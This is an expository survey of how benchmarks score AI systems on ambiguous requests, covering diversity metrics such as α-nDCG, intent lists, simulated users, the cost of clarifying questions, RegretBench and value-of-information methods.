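A page of search results is also a response with several answers. In *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008) use the query "UPS", which can mean a parcel company, a backup power supply or the University of Puget Sound. They note that the TREC conferences, which provide shared tests for search systems, would have rejected such a query as a test topic because it is obviously ambiguous.

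*Beyond Independent Relevance* (Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty, 2003) measures a ranked list's coverage by subtopic recall, the share of a topic's subtopics covered by at least one of the first K results. It applies this measure to broad topics such as the applications of robotics, for which assessors had identified 35 subtopics. To account for long lists, the paper also defines subtopic precision, the smallest number of results that could reach a given recall divided by the number the system needs. If the best possible list covers both meanings of a query in two results and a system takes four, its subtopic precision at full recall is 50%.

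Clarke, Kolla and colleagues' measure, α-nDCG, combines coverage with the order of the results. It works in three steps:

1. A page earns (1 − α)^r for each intent it serves, where r is the number of earlier pages that served the same intent. With α = 0.5, the first page for an intent earns 1, the second ½ and the third ¼.
2. The page's points are divided by log₂(1 + j), where j is its position, because users are less likely to reach the lower results.
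3. The total is divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1.

Suppose "UPS" has only two intents, the parcel company and the university, and there are at least three good pages for each. The best list of three results begins with one page for each intent. Its total is 1 + 1/1.585 + 0.5/2, or 1.88. A list of three parcel pages totals 1 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.25/2, or 1.44, so its score is 1.44/1.88, or 0.77.

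| First three results | Subtopic recall after two | Subtopic recall after three | α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, parcel, parcel | 50% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Parcel, parcel, university | 50% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Parcel, university, parcel | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

A list that omits the university still scores 0.77, since repeated pages earn partial credit. With α = 0, repetition would carry no penalty and all three lists would score 1. With α = 1, the first list would score 0.61.

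In *Diversifying Search Results*, Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009) score a list of results separately for each intent with an ordinary search measure, then average the scores, weighting each intent by the share of users who have it. In their worked example, a list scores 0.7396 for an intent that 70% of users have and 0.6612 for one that 30% have. The combined score is 0.7 × 0.7396 + 0.3 × 0.6612, or 0.716.

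Whether this discourages guessing depends on which measure is averaged. With precision (the share of results that are relevant) and equal weight on the two intents, all three lists in the table score 50%. The parcel-only list scores 100% for one user and 0% for the other, and the mixed lists score two thirds and one third. If 70% of users want the parcel company, the parcel-only list scores 70% and the mixed lists score 57%. A measure based on the position of the first relevant result would score the mixed lists higher, because they include the university's page for users who would otherwise find nothing relevant.

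TREC introduced a diversity task in 2009 and scored it with α-nDCG (α = 0.5) and intent-aware precision with equal weights. The organisers built 50 topics from search logs, each with three to eight subtopics (Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*). The topic "the current", for example, covered a Minnesota radio programme, newspapers in New Jersey and Hartford, and a magazine in San Antonio. Participants received only the query and did not see the subtopics until they had submitted their results. Assessors judged the pages separately for each subtopic.

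A traditional task also used the same queries, with one stored intent for each. For "the current", that intent was the radio programme. Assessors could mark a page that missed the stored intent as "not relevant, but reasonable" if it might fit another sensible reading of the query.

The diversity task also showed that a search system can't always cover every intent. Assessors found no relevant page for 18.1% of the subtopics, and only half of the topics had at least one relevant page for every subtopic. The scoring program left out subtopics with no relevant pages, so systems didn't lose points for not covering them.

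### When several answers help the user

The TREC organisers distinguished ambiguous queries from broad ones. Someone who types the broad query "volvo" may want both reviews and a list of dealers, but someone whose ambiguous query was meant to find a Minnesota radio programme has no use for a newspaper in Hartford. Each extra answer to an ambiguous request is therefore a small burden on the user. Precision doesn't measure this burden, because four correct answers to a request with four intents still score 100%. A benchmark can show it by reporting the average number of answers alongside coverage.

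Giving several answers adds little work for the user when they are short and clearly labelled, as with the two rental prices. Xu, Lin and Ma simulated conversations on AMBROSIA in which one question in five was ambiguous. Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked a clarifying question whenever it detected ambiguity. It also gave more users the right final answer, because when that answer was already on the screen, the system didn't have to make a second attempt that might fail. However, the simulated user always recognised the intended meaning. A real analyst might not understand the difference between the two averages, or might take the first number.

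Long lists of answers are less useful. Saparina and Lapata limit their model to five interpretations and suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are more. Giving several answers is also less useful when each one is a long document, or when another program will use the result and expects a single value.

Giving several answers doesn't work for an action that can be taken only once. In the calendar example, an agent that invites both Jacks fails under both intents, because each intent calls for inviting only one of them. A measure that only checked whether the right Jack had received an invitation would still give this response full coverage. The same is true of paying a bill or deleting a file. Coverage is a suitable measure only when the user can ignore the answers they didn't want.

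An agent can still present the two possible invitations and wait for the user to choose, which the benchmark can score as a clarifying question with the options written out. Drafts fall between asking and acting. A programming agent can prepare two versions of a change in separate copies of the project, and the user can discard one without harm. The benchmark can then check each version against its own answer key, as long as neither has changed the original project.

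## What if the list of intents or the simulated user is wrong?

Per-intent scoring doesn't rely on a single answer key, but its results depend on the list of intents and the simulated user that acts them out. The list can omit a meaning that people intend or include one that hardly anyone does. The simulated user can reveal so much that the system's questions stop mattering.

### Four ways to build the list

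AmbigQA asked people to list the meanings of each question. The typical fault in such a list is a missing meaning, because people can't write down one they didn't think of. A second annotator often exposes the problem. Baan and colleagues found that the questions one annotator treated as ambiguous and another as clear make up 0.1% of AmbigQA's training set and 8.5% of its development set. The training questions are probably no clearer, but they average only 1.02 annotations each, against 1.65 in the development set, so there was rarely a second annotator to disagree with the first.

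If each annotator independently finds 80% of the reasonable meanings, one annotator misses 20% and two together miss 4%. In practice a second annotator helps less than this, because people with similar backgrounds overlook the same meanings. Baan and colleagues describe AmbigQA as very US-centred.

Designers can also create the ambiguity themselves. A template puts k people called Jack in the address book to give the request for a meeting with Jack exactly k meanings. This guarantees those k meanings, but the request may have others the designer didn't plan, for example if Jack works in another time zone. A template can also produce differences that don't matter.

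*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans or assigning nurses. An operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. An optimization program detects such cases by solving the task with and without each fact. Two intents that differed only in vehicle 2's deadline would call for the same response and so count as one.

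A third source is a collection of documents. Ta and colleagues take most of RegretBench's questions from AmbigDocs, which pairs a question with documents about different things that share a name. Each document becomes an intent, so the list includes every namesake in the collection, however obscure, and nothing from outside it. Ta and colleagues removed obscure biographies, tiny places and ambiguities that only the documents reveal, and kept 4,836 of the 7,220 questions.

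A language model can easily write a list of intents for any request, but it may invent meanings. Baan and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed their contradictory answers to an ambiguity that doesn't exist. For instance, when a model's sampled answers named several actors for one role, its explanation was that there were several adaptations of the film.

### What a faulty list does to the scores

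Suppose we test the two systems from the earlier example on a benchmark of 100 requests, each with two reasonable intents. System A always guesses the popular meaning, while System B asks what the user meant and then succeeds 90% of the time.

The table compares a correct list with two faulty ones. In the first faulty list, 10 of the requests lack their less common intent. In the second, 10 requests have an extra intent that no real user has, and B always fails on that intent because its question offers only the two reasonable meanings. Each cell gives A's expected score, then B's, in percent.

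| List | Runs | Cumulative | All-intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 50.0 / 90.0 | 0 / 81.0 |
| Intent missing from 10 requests | 190 | 52.6 / 90.0 | 10.0 / 81.9 |
| Far-fetched intent added to 10 requests | 210 | 47.6 / 85.7 | 0 / 72.9 |

Missing intents raise the guesser's scores, especially its all-intents score. When only one intent is left on the list, a request the guesser was certain to fail becomes one it is certain to pass. If the list contained two of a request's three intents, the guesser would still fail it.

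The far-fetched intents mainly lower the scores of B, the system that asks a question. B loses 4.3 points on the cumulative score and 8.1 on the all-intents score, although it serves real users as well as before. If its question were open enough for the simulated user to name a far-fetched intent, B would keep its cumulative score and lose less than a point on the all-intents score.

The results can help designers find both faults. If a response fits no listed intent but a reviewer finds it reasonable, the list is probably missing an intent. If every system fails on an intent, even the systems that ask good questions, the intent may be far-fetched or its answer key may be wrong.

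### Checking the list against documents

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object to using human-written lists of meanings as the ground truth in *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation*. For example, the "HP" in "What is HP" can refer to Hewlett-Packard, horsepower or Harry Potter. If a company's documents never mention Harry Potter, a system that searches them can't find an answer for that meaning. But if the human list includes it, the system gains recall by producing it.

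Lee and colleagues therefore count a meaning only if a passage from the documents can answer it. Their grounded precision is the share of a system's meanings that pass this test. Grounded recall is the share of a reference list that the system covers. This list contains the human meanings and the model's meanings that pass.

Their own method for generating meanings, VERDICT, starts from the documents:

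1. A language model rewrites the question more loosely, and a search program retrieves 20 passages.
2. For each passage, the model writes a specific version of the question that the passage answers, along with the answer. If it can't, it returns nothing.
3. A program groups similar question-answer pairs and keeps the most central pair of each group.

The test used 948 ambiguous questions from ASQA. The table compares the method, which uses GPT-4o, with the human list and with meanings GPT-4o wrote without seeing any documents.

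| Source of the meanings | Meanings per question | Share of the human list found | Share with a supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 3.07 | 45.4% | 51.4% |
| VERDICT | 3.16 | 37.4% | 92.8% |
| Human annotators | 3.36 | – | 65.5% |

Which of the two methods scores higher depends on the list of intents. The model without documents finds more of the human list than VERDICT does, but its grounded recall is lower, at 49.9% compared with 57.3%.

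The last row is the main evidence against human lists, since about 35% of the annotators' meanings had no supporting passage. These meanings may still be reasonable, because the test covers only the retrieved passages, and the search may have missed the right Wikipedia page. The language model that judges whether a passage answers the question can also be wrong.

The grounded measures also have weaknesses. As Lee and colleagues write the formula, the reference list includes verified meanings from the model under evaluation, so two systems can be scored against different lists. Pooling the verified meanings of all systems into one fixed list would avoid this. A more basic limitation is that a supporting passage shows that a meaning has an answer but doesn't show that anyone has it in mind. A single document about Harry Potter would make him a valid meaning of "HP", even in a company where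 nobody asks about him.

### When nearly everyone means the same thing

Even a complete list of intents doesn't show how common each one is. Suppose a request has two possible intents, and 95% of users have the first. A system that assumes the first intent and answers at once serves 95 of every 100 users, while a clarifying question delays all 100 to help five. Yet answering at once scores only 50% if the benchmark weights the two intents equally.

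A benchmark can instead weight each intent by its share of users, as Agrawal and colleagues do for search results. If wᵣᵢ is the share for intent i of request r, the score is:

weighted score = (1/N) Σᵣ Σᵢ wᵣᵢsᵣᵢ

With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, System A, the guesser, scores 95% and System B scores 90%. Setting every weight to 1/kᵣ gives the ordinary per-request average, in which B is 40 points ahead.

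However, missing a rare intent can do serious harm. Suppose 95% of people who say "Clean up the project folder" want the old files deleted, and 5% want them moved to an archive. Archiving files the user wanted deleted wastes a minute of their time, but deleting files they wanted to keep may do permanent damage. To reflect this, designers can multiply each intent's share of users by the harm of missing it, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If missing the rare intent is 19 times as harmful, the two intents get equal weight, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95.

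Ask2Decide shows how to calculate such costs for planning tasks. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible plan and 1 if nobody can carry it out. An agent that doesn't know whether fact h holds still has to choose one plan x, and the benchmark calculates the smallest worst-case loss it can achieve:

regret(h) = minₓ max {loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true}

Assigning a fixed regret to each piece of missing information is a simplification, because the regret depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, the 10:00 return time for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second.

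Agents don't seem to judge well which questions are worth asking. Ask2Decide pairs facts that matter with similar ones that don't. Before submitting a plan, the three models that asked questions regularly had learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't.

A more practical problem with frequency weights is that designers seldom know the frequencies. AmbigQA doesn't include them, and Baan and colleagues call for new data with users' actual intents. Without such data, a benchmark can report how common an intent would have to be for the ranking to change. System A's weighted score equals the share of users who have the common intent, while B scores 90% whatever the shares are. A ranks higher only if more than 90% of users have the common intent, and a reader may be able to judge whether that is likely.

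In some tests the choice of weights makes little difference. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) measured how many missing details of an image an assistant recovered by asking questions. They scored it once with equal weights and once with details weighted by importance. The scores correlated at 0.985 or above, and 15 combinations of assistant and test condition ranked in the same order. But a language model had set the weights, and in the published example they range only from 0.5 to 0.9, which is far less extreme than a split of 95 to 5.

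Weighting the intents can't fix the all-intents score, because failing on any one intent, however rare, fails the whole request. The designer has to decide which intents are too rare to list. Another option is to drop any request in which one meaning is by far the most likely, as Ta and colleagues do. Equal weights are easier to defend for the rest, but the benchmark then provides little evidence about how systems handle requests they would do best to answer at once.

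### A simulated user who gives too much away

The simulated user must be given the hidden intent, and is often given the answer too, so it can leak either one. Baan and colleagues found the expected answer in 1.7% of their simulated user's replies. In more than half of these, the system's question already contained the answer, which leaves 0.7% of replies as true leaks. Such leaks occurred in only 1.9% of the cases where clarification turned a wrong answer into a right one, so they explain little of the benefit of asking.

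A simulated user can also do part of the system's work without stating the answer. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on the reliability of simulated users, describes a simulated traveller who was supposed to ask for expensive hotels and then have the agent choose the cheapest of them. When the agent presented two hotels, the traveller picked the cheaper one instead. The final booking was correct, so a check of the end state would pass the run even though the agent never had to compare prices.

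A simulated user that volunteers information is especially harmful to per-intent scoring. If the user reveals the full intent in reply to any question, a system that only asks "Could you tell me more?" can pass every intent. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) found a similar effect with simulated users of programming agents. One simulator, instructed to pursue a goal, tended to state everything it wanted in its first messages, and two different ways of running the agent then looked about equally successful.

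Pranav M R and colleagues audited their simulated user for this problem. They removed 1 to 15 details from a long description of an image and gave the assistant the resulting short request. The simulated user had the full description and was told to reveal one detail at a time, only when asked. Training against this user raised the share of missing details that the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Because the assistant may have learned to exploit the user, the researchers had a language model examine 667 of the user's replies to each of two trained versions, one trained with a patient user and the other with a user who might stop answering.

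| Finding | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with two or more missing details | 31% | 20% |
| Stated details that the assistant had asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Stated details that it had asked for only by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Stated details that the user had volunteered | 1% | 3% |

The simulated user rarely volunteered details, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the assistants recovered them mainly by asking. However, up to 31% of the user's replies broke the rule of revealing one detail at a time. In most questions, the assistants also named only a topic, such as a sign's appearance, and the user supplied the property, such as that the sign is weathered. The audit didn't include the untrained assistant, so it can't show whether training made such replies more common.

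A test with people provides stronger evidence. In 456 rounds with 76 participants, the trained assistant's images and descriptions were closer to the target than the untrained assistant's, and people answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90. The advantage in similarity was smaller than in simulation, at 0.014 to 0.034 compared with 0.040 to 0.195. This may be partly because the participants' own requests had a median length of 74 words, which probably left the assistant less to find out.

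Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. One AmbigQA question asks what the dog in *Midsomer Murders* is called, and one of its listed intents is the dog's breed. When a model asked which of the show's two detectives the user meant, Baan and colleagues' simulated user replied "I don't know", because the breed did not depend on the detective. They suspect a real person would have explained what they wanted.

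Checking replies for errors doesn't rule out these problems. Human reviewers in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies wrong. Yet one of the agent's two success scores ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% depending on which language model played the user.

### People correct less than simulated users do

Tang and colleagues compared simulated and human operators in Ask2Decide. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They received the hidden facts, could see whether each plan would work, and could ask for hints about which fact a question concerned. These aids were meant to let them answer as readily as an expert.

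The largest difference appeared after the agent had submitted a wrong plan. People often replied only that the plan was wrong, and 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model with ordinary instructions left it out in 7% of replies. Counting disclosed facts would not have revealed this difference, because the model gave slightly fewer facts per reply overall (1.24, compared with 1.36 for people).

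This changed the agent's results. The table shows the share of plans that could not be carried out.

| Operator | First plan | Final plan, after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48.5% | 6.1% |
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |

With the simulated operator, the agent did worse at first but recovered more fully. The difference in final plans is small and could be due to chance. Still, the differences in the two columns have opposite signs, so a designer can't correct for an unrealistic user by subtracting a few points from every score.

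Tang and colleagues then built a more realistic operator, CalOp. A program first chooses a reaction, such as rejecting a plan without giving a reason, based on how often people in the study reacted that way. A language model then selects the relevant facts and, in a second call, writes a reply of typical human length and style. CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of cases. Across 11 measures of how replies look, its replies differed from people's about half as much, on average, as the ordinary simulator's did.

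The realism came with a few errors. 1.1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented, compared with none of the ordinary simulator's. In one case, CalOp mentioned a football match without saying that the person therefore couldn't attend.

With CalOp as the operator, four recent models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks. When the models had all the facts from the start, their average loss fell from 0.60–0.98 to 0.03–0.26. In a smaller test, one model showed a large gap between these two conditions with both simulated operators, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on the choice of simulator.

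### Should a corrected guess count?

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, deal with leaks by limiting what the simulated user can say. They describe each intent by a minimal set of preferences that leaves only one correct answer. For "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", a single preference could say which of two footballers called Ronaldo the user means. The user then follows three rules:

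- If the system asks about one of the preferences, the user states it.
- If the system asks about anything else, the user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment".
- If the system answers on a wrong assumption, the user states the preferences that the answer violates.

Each conversation ends when the answer satisfies every preference, or after 10 turns. Dutta and colleagues run one conversation for each listed meaning, a total of 3,649 from 1,142 AmbigQA questions.

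The restrictions make the results depend less on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the model under test scored about 62% with the restricted user and 63% with an ordinary one. When the weaker model Phi-4 played the user, the scores were 62% and 45%. With GPT-5, the restrictions also reduced the share of cases in which the user disclosed too much from 3.1% to 1.7%. Dutta and colleagues don't intend the restricted user to imitate people realistically, and its constant readiness to correct mistakes is unlike the behaviour of the participants in Ask2Decide.

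These corrections bring back the problem that per-intent scoring was meant to solve. A system that always assumes the same meaning passes immediately when that meaning is the intended one. Under every other intent, the simulated user corrects it, so it can pass them all without asking a question.

Suppose a request has four intents, and the system executes perfectly and may revise its answer once. Without corrections, it passes 25% of the runs. If the user states the intent after 93% of wrong guesses and only rejects the answer after the rest, the system passes about 97%, assuming it picks one of the three remaining intents at random after a bare rejection. If the user states the intent only 57% of the time, as people did in Ask2Decide, the system still passes about 79%. With two intents, a rejection alone is enough because only one other intent is left.

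Dutta and colleagues therefore also report the share of conversations with no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question. GPT-5.4 reached the right answer in 63.5% of AmbigQA conversations, but only 31.8% were free of these faults. A system that never asked for clarification and guessed exactly one listed meaning of each question would get about the same share, 31.3% (1,142 of 3,649).

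Whether a corrected guess deserves credit depends partly on the guess's consequences. If the system names the wrong singer and the user corrects it, the exchange takes about as long as asking a clarifying question would have. But correcting an agent that has already invited the wrong Jack doesn't undo the invitation.

The user also has to notice the mistake. Someone asking who sang on the Gimme Shelter tour doesn't know the answer, and "Merry Clayton" doesn't tell them that the system meant the recording. A simulated user who checks the response against the hidden intent can object every time. A fairer rule would allow a correction only when the response reveals its assumption, for example by saying "Merry Clayton, on the studio recording".

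Ask2Decide avoids the question by scoring the first plan and reporting the final one separately, as a measure of recovery. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 once it could revise rejected plans. The other three models' losses started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45, so the final score alone would have hidden most of the differences in their first plans.

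A benchmark meant to score the final result can make its simulated user less likely to intervene. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, the simulated user is "lazy" and "passive" by default. Its instructions say when it may correct the agent but don't require it to, and they tell it to prefer silence or a short acknowledgement in unclear situations. Designers can check such behaviour against real conversations. *TellOnce* (2026) compared its simulated user with researchers at 790 points where they had either corrected an agent or let it continue. The simulated user stayed silent at 94% of the points where the researchers had made no correction.

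## Does scoring every intent encourage needless questions?

If a benchmark scores each intent separately and counts only successes, asking a clarifying question should never lower a system's score. A useful reply lets the system pass under intents it would otherwise have failed, and after a useless one it can still give the answer it would have given without asking. The safest policy is therefore to ask about every request, even those with only one reasonable meaning. The score doesn't reflect the time this takes users.

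Weak systems sometimes lose accuracy by asking questions. When Berant and colleagues made a small model, Gemma 2 9B, ask a clarifying question before every answer, its accuracy on a 100-point scale rose from 14.3 to 16.3 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions but fell from 35.6 to 31.9 on clear ones. A benchmark can't rely on this loss to discourage needless questions, because a model that handles longer conversations well would not lose accuracy by asking them.

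### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose a request has k equally likely intents, a correct result is worth 1 point and each question costs d points. A system that guesses and then executes perfectly can expect 1/k points. A system that asks one question, gets a reply that settles the intent and executes perfectly earns 1 − d. Asking pays when 1 − d > 1/k, which is the same as:

1 − 1/k > d

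The left-hand side is the chance that a guess would have been wrong. A question is worth asking if the penalty d is less than 0.5 points with two intents, or less than 0.75 with four. With one intent the left-hand side is zero, so a question with any penalty isn't worth asking. A benchmark that counts only successes sets d to zero.

Imperfect execution lowers the limit on the gain from asking a question. If the system carries out an intent correctly with probability c, whether it guessed the intent or asked, the gain is only c(1 − 1/k).

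The limit on d is also lower when some intents are more common than others. If a share p of users has the most common intent, guessing that intent fails the other 1 − p, so asking is worthwhile only when d is less than 1 − p. With a split of 95 to 5, the limit is 0.05. A benchmark that weights the two intents equally sets the limit at 0.5, so when d is between 0.05 and 0.5, it rewards questions that leave users worse off overall.

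Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, measured how much weighting intents equally can exaggerate the value of asking. They gave GPT-3 a clarifying question and its answer for ambiguous AmbigQA items. Accuracy rose by 18.1 points when every listed intent counted equally, but by only 10.0 points when they drew the intents from the dataset's original annotators' answers, which probably come closer to what people usually mean.

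Sometimes asking raises the expected score only if the system asks more than one question. Suppose a request has four intents, each question can only halve the list, and d is 0.3. Guessing at once earns 0.25 points on average, guessing after one question earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and asking two questions earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A system that looks only one question ahead would guess at once, even though asking two questions would earn more.

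### RegretBench: charging for the conversation

RegretBench, the July 2026 benchmark by Ta and colleagues, includes such costs in its main score. It gives each run a reward:

reward = success − token cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the system settles on the hidden intent and 0 otherwise. The deduction for tokens is a fixed amount for each token, or word fragment, that the system writes. The simulated user's tokens don't count. Penalties apply when the system asks a question that doesn't address any difference between the listed intents, keeps asking after the intent is clear, gets an uncertain or off-topic reply from the user, or reaches the limit on questions without answering. The main score is the average reward per request.

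Regret compares this reward with that of a reference planner, a program that chooses questions using the benchmark's own record of the intents and what distinguishes them:

regret = planner's reward − system's reward

Normalized regret divides this regret by the planner's advantage over the best policy of answering immediately. A value of 0 means the system did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than that policy.

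The benchmark has 6,664 requests, including the questions from AmbigDocs, the product searches, and 1,451 of the 2,000 questions in CondAmbigQA-2K, whose answers depend on an unstated condition. Ta and colleagues applied the filters described earlier and also required alternatives that were easy to tell apart. They kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because several forts have that name, but removed "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone who asks it means the same person.

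They tested 16 model configurations on the factual questions, with a cooperative simulated user and at most five clarifying questions per run. These are four of the results:

| Model | Success | Questions per run | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
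| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

(The published figures for K2-Think V2 add up to −4.32, not −4.24.)

Llama 4 Scout and GPT 4.1 identify the intent about equally often, but Scout asks nearly one more question per run and its reward is 0.22 lower. K2-Think V2 is only five points behind GPT 4.1 on success, but its reward is far below zero, which is worse than not replying.

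Most of K2-Think V2's loss comes from the length of its messages, not the number of its questions. Counting the final answer as a message, it used about 17 times as many tokens per message as GPT 4.1. If its messages had been as short as GPT 4.1's, its reward would have been close to zero. Token count is therefore a rough measure of the burden on users. If some of those tokens are reasoning hidden from the user, they use computing power without adding to that burden.

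The ranking also depends on the penalty for each token. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 4.1 are level at the penalty Ta and colleagues chose. If the conversations stayed the same, halving the penalty would put Gemini ahead by about 0.01, and doubling it would put GPT 4.1 ahead by about 0.03. Ta and colleagues note that a high-stakes application may prefer an extra confirmation to a shorter conversation.

Comparing models with the planner adds little to the reward score. For 15 of the 16 configurations, reward and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, so the planner earns almost the full point every time and regret is almost equal to 1 minus the reward. The planner also starts with the list of intents, which the tested models have to work out for themselves. Normalized regret is more informative because it shows whether asking helped. K2-V2 almost never asked and has a value of 1.02, while Llama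 4 Scout asked two questions per run and did barely better, at 0.97. In the product searches, none of the three models tested did clearly better than answering at once, with values of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01.

Rewards fell when the simulated user was less helpful. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both earned about 0.57 with the cooperative user. When the user sometimes contradicted themselves, Qwen fell to 0.40 and Maverick to 0.49, and both asked more questions. A ranking based only on cooperative conversations would not have shown this gap between the two models.

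RegretBench can't be used to detect whether a system also asks questions about clear requests, because its filters leave only ambiguous ones. For these, one good question is almost always worth asking, since identifying one of two equally likely intents gains 0.5 points, while the token penalty for a whole conversation with GPT 4.1 is about 0.11. The reward does discourage third and fourth questions.

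### Asking only when it helps

A system can also try to judge for itself whether a question is needed. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, estimates how widely the likely intents are spread. The model writes a clarifying question and then ten replies that a user might give. A second language model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the share of replies in each group becomes the estimated probability pᵢ of that intent. The spread is the entropy of these probabilities:

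entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the sampled replies meant awards she had won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. An even split would give 1 bit, and complete agreement would give 0.

Zhang and Choi let each method choose a fixed share of requests to clarify. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, clarifying the 30% of questions with the highest entropy produced 49% of the improvement from clarifying all of them, compared with the 30% expected from random selection. A simpler method that measures the spread of the model's final answers did equally well in this test. In four of six combinations of model and task, INTENT-SIM was the best at identifying requests that clarification would fix, but its scores across all six ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

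Dutta and colleagues later tried the method on GPT-5.4, alongside two sets of instructions. One told the model to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. The other told it when and how to ask, and came from an automated review of the mistakes in 600 earlier conversations. These are the results on AmbigQA:

| Method | Right answer | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Conversations without a fault |
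|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 31.8% |
| INTENT-SIM | 62.0% | 0.86 | 0.07 | 29.6% |
| Ask whenever ambiguous | 59.8% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 24.6% |
| Instructions from past mistakes | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39.5% |

INTENT-SIM made little difference. Telling the model to ask whenever the request was ambiguous removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but the model then repeated itself nearly twice per conversation. It often asked about finer and finer variants of a point the user had already settled, or asked for confirmation of something it had understood correctly. Accuracy varies by only five points across the four rows, partly because Dutta and colleagues' simulated user corrects wrong guesses.

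Entropy also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake, which can be far worse for an instruction to delete files than for a question about a singer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from decision theory that does. The system estimates the best result it can expect if it acts now, then the average of the best results it could expect after each possible reply. The difference is the value of information, and the system asks only if this exceeds the penalty for asking. The break-even formula above is a special case, in which a reply raises the expected result from 1/k to 1.

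In Dong and colleagues' tests, a language model estimated the probabilities. One test was a game of twenty questions in which correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, and the best of several simpler policies that the researchers had tuned scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, and a policy of never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule would have led the system to ask nothing at that penalty, so the model had presumably overestimated the value of the replies.

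*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026) introduces REVOIR, a version for open-ended requests. REVOIR keeps a short, weighted list of possible intents, simulates the user's replies to several candidate questions, and scores the response it would give after each reply.

The paper tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulation in which an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked questions, though that agent had no such examples. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions.

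On CondAmbigQA, a variant of REVOIR designed to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, regardless of the effect on the answer, was nearly as correct as REVOIR itself. With GPT-5.4-mini, this variant and an entropy-based method asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Many of their questions therefore concerned differences that hardly affected the answer.

When users could correct a wrong answer, a small model running REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method, because it often answered first and waited for an objection. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer was no substitute for REVOIR, since it asked very few questions at anything above low effort. All of these users were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can make the mistake in the four-intent example.

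### Clear requests and a separate count

These methods help a system choose its questions, but a benchmark still has to detect the needless ones. The simplest way is to include unambiguous requests as controls and record whether the system asks about them. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports both the share of clear tasks that a model answers without asking a question and the share of vague tasks on which it asks at least one. A system that always asks or never asks therefore gets 0% on one of the two measures.

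The benchmark has to report results on its controls, the clear requests, separately. If it only checks whether the final answer is right, a system that always asks a question can pass every control. If it deducts points for needless questions but then reports a cumulative score, the deductions carry little weight, because each clear request supplies only one request-intent pair while an ambiguous request supplies several.

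Controls don't catch needless questions about ambiguous requests, such as a fourth question after the third has resolved the ambiguity. *When and What to Ask* therefore also records how often a model asks a question after it has all the information it needs, and Pu and colleagues flag questions that repeat an earlier one or whose answer is already in the task.

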